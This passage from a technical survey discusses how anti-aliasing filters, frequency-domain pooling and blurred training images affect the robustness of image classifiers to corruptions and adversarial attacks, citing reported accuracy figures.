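In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring discards information. The strongest of the three filters lowered the average error on corrupted images from 60.6% to 58.1%. The error fell most on noise and pixelation, but it also fell on defocus and zoom blur. Zhang calls blurs low-frequency corruptions because they preserve low frequencies, while Yin and colleagues class them as high-frequency because they change high frequencies. Zhang left tests of adversarial attacks to future work.

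Azulay and Weiss, in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), tested these filtered networks with their own protocols and found that filtering helped relatively little with small shifts on ImageNet. For images unlike those in the training set, moving the picture by one pixel still changed the predicted label up to 20% of the time.

A small blur kernel reduces aliasing but can't remove it. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) therefore downsamples in the frequency domain and proves that this is the optimal way to avoid aliasing. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) use a similar operation for adversarial robustness in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*. Their layer takes the Fourier transform, keeps the quarter of the frequencies that the smaller grid can represent and transforms back.

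The layer improved robustness very little by itself. In an 18-layer residual network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 7.2% to 10.0% under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 (an eighth of the usual size), and from 74.4% to 74.7% on corrupted images.

It made a large difference when combined with one-step adversarial training. One-step training often ends in *catastrophic overfitting*, the collapse under stronger attacks that Qin and colleagues saw. Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increases when this happens. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks with one-step training at a limit of 8/255, which AutoAttack also used.

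| Pooling | 18-layer network: clean | AutoAttack | Wide residual network: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 0.1 |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.9 | 3.8 | 82.3 | 28.5 |
| Zhang's blur | 86.2 | 0.1 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| Low-frequency pooling | 84.8 | 36.7 | 84.9 | 38.4 |

Zhang's blur didn't prevent the collapse, so on CIFAR-10 a partial filter was no substitute for an exact one. On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks collapsed, low-frequency pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.1% to 15.4%. Most of its value seems to lie in keeping a cheap training method from failing. PGD training took 3.3 times as long per pass through the data and ended about two points more robust. (The paper labels that comparison AutoAttack, but the figure for low-frequency pooling is its PGD accuracy from the main results.)

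Grabinski and colleagues also plotted the perturbations that AutoAttack found. These were fine-grained for the standard network, but for the filtered one they changed the overall structure of the image, using the frequencies that the pooling keeps.

With the same one-step training, replacing standard pooling with low-frequency pooling raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 71.8% to 76.2% in the small network but lowered it from 77.3% to 75.4% in the wide one. These averages don't separate blur from noise.

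### Visual cortex and blurred training images

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which puts a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of a trainable network. The model consists of filters that each respond to stripes of one orientation and spatial frequency, followed by simple nonlinear functions and random noise. On ImageNet, they reported large gains under attacks with small perturbations and much smaller gains on common corruptions. Part of the gain under attack depends on the noise, and random outputs make robustness easy to overestimate, so the result is weaker evidence for the filters than it may seem.

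Jang and Tong changed the training images rather than the architecture. They noted that much of what people see is blurred, especially away from the centre of gaze, while standard datasets contain mostly sharp photographs. In 2024 they reported that networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred images were more sensitive to shape, more robust to several kinds of visual noise and more accurate at predicting the brain's responses to objects.

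For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues trained a network on the other types they could generate and tested it on the one left out. When they left out Gaussian blur, the network's accuracy on it was 94.5%, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary network. This gain is unsurprising because the training set included defocus blur, a very similar filter. Training on blurred images teaches a network to classify images without fine detail, but it does not teach it to resist slowly varying perturbations.
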